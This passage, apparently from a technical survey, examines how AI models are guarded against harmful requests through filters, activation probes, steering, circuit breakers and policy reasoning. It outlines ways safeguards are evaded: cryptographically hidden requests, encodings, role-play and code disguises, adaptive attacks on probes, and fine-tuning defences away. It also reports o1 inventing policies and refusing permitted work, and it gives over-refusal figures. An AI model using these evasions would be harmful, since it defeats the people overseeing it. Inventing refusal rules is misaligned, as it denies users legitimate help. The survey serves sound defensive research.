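by squaring the number $r$ $t$ times in a row. The maker knows the secret primes $p$ and $q$, and can replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $p=7$, $q=11$ and $t=10$, for example, the exponent is 1,024 and its remainder after division by 60 is 4. The solver squares ten times and the maker only twice. Real puzzles use enormous primes, and the proof sets $t$ so that the model has time to finish and the filter does not.

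In the proof, the solution to the puzzle unlocks an encrypted harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. $G'$ uses them in place of the random draws with which a language model picks its words, so the result reads like any other prompt from $G$. The model can recover the digits, solve the puzzle and carry out the request. The filter runs out of time before it could notice that the digits weren't random. It follows that

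$$\Pr[F \text{ flags a prompt from } G'] \le \Pr[F \text{ flags a prompt from } G] + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is negligibly small. The left side is the filter's recall on the hidden requests, and the first term on the right is its false-positive rate. A filter that flags 1% of innocent prompts will therefore catch only about 1% of these harmful ones. A cascade has the same problem if its first stage is a weak filter, because that stage cannot tell which prompts to escalate.

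The result for output filters holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. To prove it, Ball and colleagues construct both a model and a measure of harm. The measure represents what happens when somebody acts on the model's answer, and it may take far longer to compute than the filter can run. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem concerns harder cases, such as a business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain clients.

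Neither theorem gives the miss rate of a real guard in front of a real model. The model in the first proof has a special routine for finding and solving hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues concede that it "may exhibit contrived behavior". They reply that an external filter should work with any model, and that contrived attacks in cryptography have later turned into real ones. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a guarantee, but it doesn't show how many ordinary harmful requests a filter that uses little compute would catch, which could be most of them.

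The revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments with two guard models from 2024. The models let through 34% and 79% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Simple encodings of the prompts raised the first model's rate to between 66% and 88%. A filter could reject any text that looks encoded, though it would also refuse some harmless puzzles and programming questions, but this wouldn't work on the prompts in the theorem because they show no visible sign of encoding.

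Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's own. Their proof shows that a much weaker filter can fail, but not that a filter with both would succeed. The theorem on prompts does not cover a classifier that reads the model's activations, because that classifier can use what the model has already computed from the prompt.

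## Reading and changing the model's internal activations

A probe reuses what the model has already computed from a request, so it adds almost no computation. Developers can also change the activations so that the model refuses a harmful request or becomes incoherent while giving a harmful answer. Only those who run the model can use either method.

### Harmfulness and refusal are separate signals

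To find how a model represents a concept, researchers often compare averages. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activation $h$ at the same layer and the same position in the text each time, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

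The result, $v$, is a direction in activation space. A new request with activation $h$ gets the score $v \cdot h$, which is high when $h$ resembles the activations of the harmful requests.

The choice of token position matters. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, where earlier work had described a single signal. Chat software adds a few marker tokens after the user's text to mark the start of the model's turn, and models sometimes stopped refusing when Zhao and colleagues removed them. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, including the markers.

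The model wrongly answered some harmful requests. At the last token of the instruction, the activations for these requests were close to those for harmful requests it refused. At the last marker, they were close to those for harmless requests it answered. So activations at the first position reflect whether the request is harmful, and activations at the second reflect whether the model is about to answer or refuse.

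Zhao and colleagues also tested the two directions by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish them. The researchers instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". Because the two directions push the answer opposite ways, they can't represent the same thing. The bomb result also suggests that the refusal direction mostly makes refusing words such as "No" and "Sorry" more likely, and may not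 represent a decision to decline.

Some jailbreaks work by lowering the refusal signal while the harm signal stays high. Training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal, so a company that lets customers retrain its models could still detect harmful requests after a customer had trained the refusals away. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that uses the harm signal and found that it matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 across several kinds of jailbreak. On requests that use persuasion, tested with Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

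Other jailbreaks do keep the model from detecting the harm, at least at first. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined three kinds of successful attack on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Role-play attacks lowered the refusal signal and left the harm signal in place. Reworded requests lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal high, and the model still complied, so a high refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. Requests disguised as programming tasks lowered both signals.

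Both signals returned in the activations during the answers, strongly for the first two kinds of attack and moderately for the disguised code. A probe that reads only the prompt can therefore miss a harmful request that a probe on the answer would catch partway through.

### Recognition without enforcement

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, describe a gap between recognizing harmful requests and refusing them. They trained a small probe on every layer of several open-weight models, using the activation at the prompt's last token. When they put harmful requests in role-play and similar framings, refusals fell by 41%, but the performance of the middle-layer probes fell by only 6%.

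In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the activations for a wrapped request stayed fairly close to those for the original request through the middle layers, but diverged sharply after layer 25. Liu and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly determine the next word, and that the model's tendency to follow instructions can outweigh the earlier signal there. They don't claim that the model uses the information their probes detect.

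That caution is necessary because the probes were trained with 1,000 sexual prompts as the harmful examples and 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home as the harmless ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting sexual content. The probes did flag 91% of a set of jailbreak prompts on other subjects, but that set contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. On a mixed collection that included tweets, a detector combining several layers ranked a random harmful text above a random harmless one between 60% and 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

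### How a probe judges an unfinished answer

A probe that runs during the answer has to give a verdict at every token, before anyone knows how the answer ends. Cunningham and colleagues built one at Anthropic. At token $t$ it joins the activations from all layers into one long list, $\psi_t$, takes a weighted sum, and turns it into a probability:

$$z_t = w^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

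Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. One odd token can produce a high score in a harmless text, so during training the probe averages its scores over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores +10, the average is about −3.1, which is well on the harmless side. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

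The labels cause a harder problem. Each training exchange has a single label for the whole text, but the probe has to learn a score for every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same innocent question about chemistry. One goes on to dangerous instructions and the other stays harmless. During the shared opening the activations are identical, so the probe must give both exchanges the same probability $p$. The ordinary training loss is $-\log p$ for the exchange labelled harmful and $-\log(1-p)$ for the one labelled harmless, which adds up to

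$$-\log p - \log(1-p)$$

This sum is lowest at $p = 1/2$, where $1/p = 1/(1-p)$, so training pushes the probe to rate a harmless opening as 50% likely to be harmful. This narrows the gap between the probe's scores for harmless openings and for real harm, wherever the operator sets the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm:

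$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \omega_t \, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad \omega_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar{z}_s}}$$

Here $y$ is the label of the exchange and $\ell$ is the ordinary loss. In a harmful exchange, for example, 50 positions in the opening might score −4 and 50 later positions +4. With equal weights, the opening would add about 2.0 to the loss, and training would push its scores up. With the new weights, each later position counts about 3,000 times as much as each opening position, so the opening adds only about 0.001 and the probe can keep rating it as harmless.

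The loss still penalizes false alarms heavily. If one position in a harmless exchange of 100 positions scores +4 while the others score −4, it receives 97% of the weight and the loss is about 3.9, compared with about 0.06 under equal weights. This heavy penalty makes sense for a probe that can cut off an answer with a single flag.

The team tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each check to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The probe did best with both averaging and weighting, worse with only one of them, and worst with neither. The weighted loss also beat two alternatives based on the highest score so far. Windows shorter or longer than about 16 tokens let more attacks through.

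The probe also worked best when it read every layer. About 1.4% of attacks then succeeded, and more succeeded whenever it read fewer layers. The full probe almost matched a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The test used recorded attacks, which could not adapt to the probe.

Liu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, an automated search with full knowledge of the probe. Against a probe on one layer, it succeeded every time, after 13 steps on average. Against probes on several layers at once, it succeeded at most 58% of the time, because changes that lowered the score at one layer tended to raise it at another. The attack failed when it also had to keep the activations close to those of a refused request, and the team concluded that such attacks are effectively infeasible. But real attackers don't face that restriction,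 and 58% is still a high success rate.

### What probes cost

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much compute a probe needs for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. The probe has 46 × 4,096 = 188,416 weights, and each needs one multiplication and one addition, so the probe uses about 377,000 operations per token. At two operations per weight, a guard model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

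Training a probe can also take little data. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores the average activation for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts at each layer. It classifies a new prompt by which average its activations are closer to, adjusting for how much activations normally vary. A thousand labelled prompts were enough to match guard models, so an operator of an open-weight model could train a probe for its own policy. The check adds less than 0.001% to the computation needed to process a prompt.

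With the open model OLMo 2 7B, the method reached an average F1 of 90.2% over eight test sets, compared with 88.9% for WildGuard, the best of five guard models. With Qwen3 8B, the average was 86.0%, so how well the method works depends on the model it reads. The method flagged about 1% of benign prompts, so most of its flags would be wrong where harmful prompts are rare.

Other options need slightly more computing power. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared several at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained the classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought help with biological weapons, and measured detection at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The compute figures below are partly illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential.

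| Check on the prompt | Cost, as a share of running the protected model | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest separate classifier, which costs 0.6% |
| Linear probe using the highest running average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe after an added question about harm | 3% | About the same as the running-average probe |
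| Copy of the model with its last layer retrained to classify | 4.25% | Close to a separate classifier costing 25% |

The last option reuses the protected model's computation for all the earlier layers and retrains only the top layer. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement. The test used attacks aimed at other models by people who knew nothing of these checks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model that the attacker is manipulating.

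### Long inputs and unfamiliar traffic

Averaging scores over a whole text fails when the harmful part is short. Suppose the mailbox assistant has read 900,000 tokens of email, of which 100 contain a harmful instruction. If those 100 tokens score +5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless mailbox. Taking the highest score over any short stretch would find the instruction, but it would also give a harmless mailbox hundreds of thousands of chances to set off a false alarm.

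Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both kinds of failure on requests about cyberattacks and on long inputs made mostly of program code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Except where noted in the table, they trained the probes only on short texts and conversations.

| Check | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
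|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 8% | 48% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 2% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 88% | 0% | 3% | 43% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1% | 1.2% | 5% | 36% |
| Attention probe, highest average over 10 tokens | 3% | 1.2% | 11% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6% | 0.7% | 20% | 21% |

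The running-average probe did well in Anthropic's comparison but flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations here. One likely reason is that it was trained on whole-text averages, which are much steadier than the highest score over a short stretch. Anthropic's later probe averages over short stretches both in training and in use.

Training directly on long inputs also fixed the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens did not fit in the chips' memory. The team chose the probe that takes the highest average over 10 tokens for further experiments, and the work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. That probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those disguised as stories. The latter was twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when reading the text. Probes and language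 models make partly different mistakes, so operators often combine them.

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Many of their results also have wide margins of error. These make the ranking of the better probes uncertain, but they cannot account for the difference between 88% and 3% on long attacks.

### Steering the model towards refusal

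A probe leaves enforcement to other software. Steering can make the model itself refuse, by adding a multiple of the refusal direction to its activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{refusal}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Chua and colleagues recount experiments from 2024 in which adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests and removing it stopped them refusing harmful ones. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that any one of several distinct directions can control safety refusals about equally well, but that even five together did not reliably control refusals in general contexts.

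Adding the refusal direction to every request would also block honest users, so most steering systems first check whether a request is harmful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several designs, including one that switches steering on when the activations match a harmful pattern, one that uses a probe as the switch, and one that varies the steering strength with the harmfulness and refusal signals. Its own method steers towards a constructive alternative as well as towards refusal. *AlphaSteer* (2025) computes the added term from the activation itself, under a constraint intended to keep the term near zero for harmless prompts. All of these designs depend on telling harmful activations from harmless ones, so they can make the same mistakes as a probe.

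Those mistakes can make the model less useful. Chua and colleagues tested CAST, the design that matches activation patterns, on Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals on a set of harmless prompts rose from 11% to 28%, and the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 58%. The average success rate of four attacks fell only from 43% to 36%. Chua and colleagues developed a competing method, and a more carefully tuned version of CAST might do better.

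Steering for other purposes can also affect safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that steering directions partly align with the refusal direction, and that their use consistently changes how often attacks succeed. An operator who steers a model towards a friendlier tone, for instance, would need to retest its refusals.

### Circuit breakers and later methods

Training can build the change into the model, so that no extra step runs with each request. In the best-known version, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used training to disrupt the activations that lead to a harmful answer, whichever jailbreak produced them. They needed examples of these activations, but a model that refuses well rarely produces them, so they trained on harmful answers with the requests removed.

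The loss has two parts. For a harmful example $x_s$, it compares the activations of the original model with those of the model in training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s), h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising it turns the new activations away from those that produced the harmful answer, and the model then produces a refusal or incoherent text. For a harmless example $x_r$, the loss keeps the activations where they were:

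$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r) \rVert_2$$

Training begins with all the weight on rerouting and gradually shifts it until the two parts count equally.

Across ten test conditions, most of them strong attacks, the average share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. Scores on general tests changed by less than 1%. However, the Llama model refused 6.2% of harmless WildChat requests, up from 2.2%. That is a large increase for a public service, given that Cunningham and colleagues later set their probe to refuse 0.1% of requests from the same collection.

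Zou and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the same data, and stopped the answer when a probe flagged any token as harmful. At similar rates of over-refusal, 3.1% of attacks on the Llama model succeeded against circuit breakers, 6.8% against a small neural-network probe and 9.0% against a linear one. So just reading the activations provided much of the protection. However, the attackers did not know about the probes, and would probably have done better if they had.

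Later tests were less favourable to circuit breakers. Chua and colleagues compared them with several other methods, including their own, HARC, on two open-weight models. The over-refusal figures below come from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks that succeed | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless prompts refused | Qwen2.5 7B: attacks that succeed | Qwen2.5 7B: harmless prompts refused |
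|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Conditional steering (CAST) | 35.5% | 28.3% | 58.9% | 12.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Circuit breakers cut successful attacks by almost three quarters on one model but by only a fifth on the other. The original circuit-breaker recipe used XSTest prompts as examples on which the model should stay unchanged, so if Chua and colleagues followed it, their over-refusal figures for circuit breakers are too favourable. RepBend, which changes activations along learned safety directions, stopped nearly every attack on the Qwen model but also refused every harmless prompt.

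HARC tries to close the gap between recognising harm and refusing. For a harmful prompt, its training loss includes

$$\max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

where each $p$ measures how strongly the activations point in the harmfulness or refusal direction, and $m$ is the level both should reach. For harmless prompts, training pushes both signals down. A similar term covers the first 32 tokens of the answer, for attacks that hide their harm in the prompt. Another keeps the model's behaviour on harmless requests close to the original.

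Requests disguised as programming tasks still succeeded 29% of the time on the Llama model and 34% on the Qwen model. The activations for these requests had little of either signal to begin with, so there was little for the training to strengthen. Combining HARC with training on preferred and rejected answers reduced the success rate on Llama to 6%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3.5% to 10%. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed against HARC.

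Anyone who holds the weights can weaken defences of this kind, and about 160 harmful training examples were enough to break HARC.

### A score without a reason

An operator can log a probe's score at every token, along with the threshold and the versions of the probe and the model. A reviewer can then see where in the text the score first crossed the threshold, which is useful in a long exchange, but can't tell from the scores what was wrong. A guard model that reads a policy can at least output the rule it applied, even if its written reasoning is unreliable. If a probe scores a nurse's question about overdoses at 0.93, the reviewer still has to read the question and decide which rule, if any, it breaks.

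An auditor also couldn't tell from the weights whether a probe detects harm. In the all-layer example, the weights are 188,416 numbers fitted to whatever separated the training examples, which may not be harm. The probes that Liu and colleagues trained on sexual prompts and domestic scenes could produce the same confident score for a threat and for an explicit but permitted story. To find such errors, an auditor has to run the probe on labelled cases that differ from its training data.

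An auditor checking an old verdict also needs the same version of the model that produced it, because storing the activations is impractical. At two bytes per number, the same example would need about 377 kilobytes per token, or 377 megabytes for 1,000 tokens. The auditor must instead run the saved text through the model again and recompute the score. For a hosted model, usually only the company that made the decision can do that.

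Steering and circuit breakers leave even less to examine. A steering system can log whether its switch was on, but a model with circuit breakers only produces a refusal or a broken answer. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe to detect when a circuit breaker has taken effect. The software could then stop the answer and tell the user that the system considers the request harmful.

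## Having the model reason about the policy before it answers

A model with circuit breakers refuses without giving a reason. Developers can also train a reasoning model to work through the written policy in its chain of thought and decide there whether to help, writing out its decision and reasons before it answers.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI introduced the best-known version in December 2024, for its o-series of reasoning models. Earlier methods taught refusal by example. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, a model rates the answers using written principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points out that both methods use the policy only to produce labels, so the model being trained has to work out the rules from examples. A guard model trained only on labels also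 has to infer its rules this way.

Deliberative alignment shows the model the policy during training:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They put the relevant part of the policy in the model's standing instructions and give it a prompt on that subject. The model writes its reasoning, which refers to the policy, and then its answer.
3. A second model that can read the policy scores the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.
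4. They delete the policy from the standing instructions and fine-tune the model on the prompts, reasoning and answers that remain. The model now has to recall the policy from memory.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts, and the same judge rewards answers that follow the policy.

No person has to write any reasoning or answers. Since the model learns the policy during training, the operator doesn't pay to include it in every request. But changing the policy requires more training, whereas the operator of a guard like gpt-oss-safeguard can edit the policy text.

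In OpenAI's main example, a user encodes a question about taking payments that the police can't trace, and tells the o1 model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the question in its reasoning, notes that the user is trying to trick it, finds the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. A filter that can't decode the message could judge only the encoded text.

In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) compared it with GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers without reasoning first.

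| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests: safe responses | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from WildChat: safe responses | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones (XSTest): answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmful prompts with images: safe responses | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless prompts with images: answered | 48% | 96% |

On text, o1 was safer and also refused less. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from deliberative alignment.

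Later o-series models kept some of this advantage. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested several commercial models against two kinds of jailbreak. OpenAI's o4-mini responded safely 80% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first. Both answered about 90% of harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 responded safely more often, 89% of the time, but answered only 82% of the harmless prompts.

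A model that reasons about a policy from memory may also invent a rule. OpenAI ran a monitor over 102,443 responses from o1-preview and found 91 in which the model had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. That is about one response in 1,100, so this error alone comes close to the 0.1% refusal rate that Anthropic allowed for its probe. In one case, o1 refused to write a study plan for a university application after its reasoning drifted from admissions essays to academic cheating to "doping". Because the reasoning is written out, a reviewer can at least see how the mistake happened.

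### Before, during or after the reasoning

Deliberative alignment leaves the model to decide when in its reasoning to consider the policy. Other methods fix the moment.

The earliest is before the first word of reasoning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, found that small DeepSeek reasoning models were much safer with their reasoning switched off. Their method, PreSafe, uses a safer model as a teacher, which can be the same model without reasoning. They record which requests the teacher refuses and train a small classifier to predict this. They then attach a temporary probe to the reasoning model, which reads its activations on the prompt, and train the two together with the loss

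$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

The first term teaches the model to refuse harmful requests at once and to reason normally about harmless ones. The second term is small when the probe's predicted chance of refusal matches the classifier's, so minimizing it pushes information about harm into the activations before the reasoning starts. The team removes the probe after training. On a hard test set, adding the second term reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against a 7-billion-weight model from 53.6% to 18.8%.

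A system can instead check each step of the reasoning. In Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SFCoT*, a separate program gives every step a safety score between 0 and 1:

$$S = 0.3\,S_{\text{words}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{meaning}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{policy}}$$

The first part of the score comes from a list of sensitive words, the second from a small model, and the third from a check of the step against the rest of the reasoning. The program lets safe steps pass and ends the reasoning at a clearly unsafe one. For a doubtful step, it writes several paraphrases and scores them too. If the scores vary widely, it rewrites the step, on the theory that a harmless statement should stay harmless when reworded. The weights look questionable because the policy part is meant to catch a harmful plan made of innocent steps, yet a step that fails it completely can still score 0.8.

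The third option is to have the model judge a draft of its answer. Cao and colleagues argue that a disguised request may fool a model, but the harm is usually plain once the model tries to answer. In their answer-then-check method, the model summarises its intended answer in one to five sentences, compares the summary with the policy, and then either answers or refuses. They trained it on about 80,000 examples, using a model without safety training to write the harmful drafts because most models refuse to. The summary may contain harmful material, so the operator has to hide everything before the final answer.

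A second version adds reinforcement learning that rewards a safe summary as well as a safe answer. If the summary is already safe, the check has little left to catch, so the model must be making much of its judgment while it drafts.

| Judgment made | Test | Successful attacks, before and after | Effect on harmless use | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning (PreSafe) | 250 jailbreak prompts, six models | 51–64% to 14–25% | 7–14% of ordinary instructions refused, compared with 4–17% before | No extra step; refusals skip the reasoning |
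| At each step (SFCoT) | 195 jailbreak prompts, Qwen3 8B | 59% to 12% | Scores on three general tests fall by about 7 points | No figures published |
| After a draft (answer-then-check) | Harmful requests, plain and with seven kinds of attack, Llama 3.1 8B | 50% to 10%, or to 1% with reinforcement learning | 95–97% of harmless test prompts answered, compared with 93% before | 35% more on maths problems, 26% fewer on harmful requests |

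The three methods were tested too differently to rank, and nobody has yet run them all on the same model and attacks. Each did beat a plausible alternative in its own tests. PreSafe worked better with its second term than without it. Pan and colleagues' method left 12% of attacks successful, compared with 45% for a filter on the finished answer. Cao and colleagues' method, trained on 63,000 examples from a public collection, gave better protection than ordinary fine-tuning on all 262,000.

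The first two methods are weakest in their effects on harmless use. A model that refuses 7% to 14% of ordinary instructions would be unacceptable as a public assistant, although the untrained models in that test were not much better. R2D, a rival method that trains models to reason about safety, refused between 37% and 72% of the same instructions. With SFCoT, the model's score on school mathematics fell from 90% to 83%, though few of those problems can have contained anything dangerous. Pan and colleagues also sent 23% of reasoning steps for paraphrasing. If each step had four paraphrases, for example, that would nearly double the number of scores to compute.

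Answer-then-check did better on harmless prompts, but the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning lost about 4 points on average in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Llama Guard was the judge during that training and also produced the attack figures in the table. Two other evaluators gave similarly high scores, so the model probably hadn't just learned to score well with Llama Guard.

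### Recognising harm and still complying

Reasoning gives a model more chances to notice harm, but the model may still comply. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's activations and ran it over the whole chain of thought. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted refusal score rose during the reasoning, stayed about as high as in well-aligned models, and then fell sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the reasoning just before the answer. Phi-4 and Qwen3, which resist attacks better, showed little or no drop.

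The team traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

Yin and colleagues then used the drop to choose training data, picking the 700 of 40,000 safety examples whose scores fell most between the reasoning and the end. Training on these cut the rate of successful attacks on two small DeepSeek models from about 32% to between 3% and 5% on one test set, nearly as good a result as training on all 40,000. This suggests that the models already had most of what they needed to refuse.

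It's less clear that the models were ever going to refuse. The probe was trained on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary chats paired with answers, so it could score well by detecting a harmful subject. Zhao and colleagues had found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The high score during reasoning may therefore mean only that the model detected the harm, not that it was going to refuse and then changed course. Switching off the heads made refusals more common whichever interpretation is right, but the team didn't measure how often the altered models refused harmless requests.

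Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that whether a model will refuse is often settled well before it answers. They trained probes on four open-weight models to predict refusal from the first token of reasoning. Given one prompt that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the probe rated the refused prompt as more likely to be refused 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the prompts. The token's text was almost useless for predicting refusal, so the information was in the activations.

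They also cut the reasoning off partway and had the model write eight answers from that point. If a share $q$ of the answers are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure of disagreement is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After a fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, which corresponds to about 95% of the answers agreeing. The rest of the reasoning rarely changed the outcome.

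Some early decisions are fine, since many requests are obviously harmful or harmless. The more damaging result is that turning reasoning on didn't make any of the four models better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models answered more of both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered fewer of both. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same outcome with reasoning on or off. The existing methods Ri and colleagues tried for making models deliberate about safety mostly increased refusals of harmless requests.

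All four models are small by current standards, but larger ones also fail to act on what they have worked out. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that 15 models refused harmful requests much less often when they had to infer the aim from a long text than when the text stated it. With the longest texts, GPT-5.2 responded safely to every stated request but to only 75–82% of the inferred ones.

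### Does more reasoning make a model more robust?

The strongest evidence that longer reasoning helps a model resist attacks comes from OpenAI. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini with increasing amounts of reasoning against increasingly determined attackers. When the rule was clear, such as to ignore instructions planted in a web page, the attackers' success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though the models had not been trained against these attacks.

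Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. They needed about 16 at each of the three levels in between, so the gain wasn't steady. Prompts that had worked at another level succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

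More reasoning did little to stop an automated attacker seeking help with misuse. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often rewrote the request without the harmful purpose, and answering the new version might not break any rule. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't fix a vague one. They also attribute part of the attacker's success to their scoring, which counted some permitted answers as successful attacks.

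Tests on open-weight models show the same split. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models that were forced to reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B had a clear rule to apply, because its prompt told it to ignore planted instructions. With the longest reasoning, it ignored about 75% of them, up from 35%. Longer reasoning made almost no difference on plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% at every length.

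*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested several kinds of attack and found that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already hard to attack. What the model reasons about may matter too. In *RAPO* (2026), models that refused jailbreaks had spent a larger share of their reasoning on safety than models that complied, and the share shrank as the attacks became more complex. But a model that is about to refuse will naturally write about safety, so this doesn't prove that more safety reasoning would produce more refusals.

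Results are somewhat better on newer models. Fu and colleagues found that a higher effort setting made models refuse more requests whose harmful aim they had to infer, though it cost more and some unsafe answers remained.

Longer reasoning is a liability if other people can read it. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests, this time counting any harmful text in the reasoning as a failure. On planted instructions, the success rate of one 14-billion-weight model fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. Their explanation is simple. If each token has a chance $p$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token in $L$ is

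$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real risks aren't constant from token to token, but the total risk does rise with length. Hiding the reasoning removes most of this danger in a chatbot. It doesn't help when the model can call tools while it reasons, because a harmful call takes effect before there is any answer to check.

### The same model as author and judge

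The case for having the model reason about the policy before it answers is strongest when the right response depends on context. A filter can only block a disguised message about self-harm, but a model that works out what the person means can offer support. Cao and colleagues included such cases in their training. Two language models used as judges chose the supportive answer over a plain refusal in 88% to 95% of cases.

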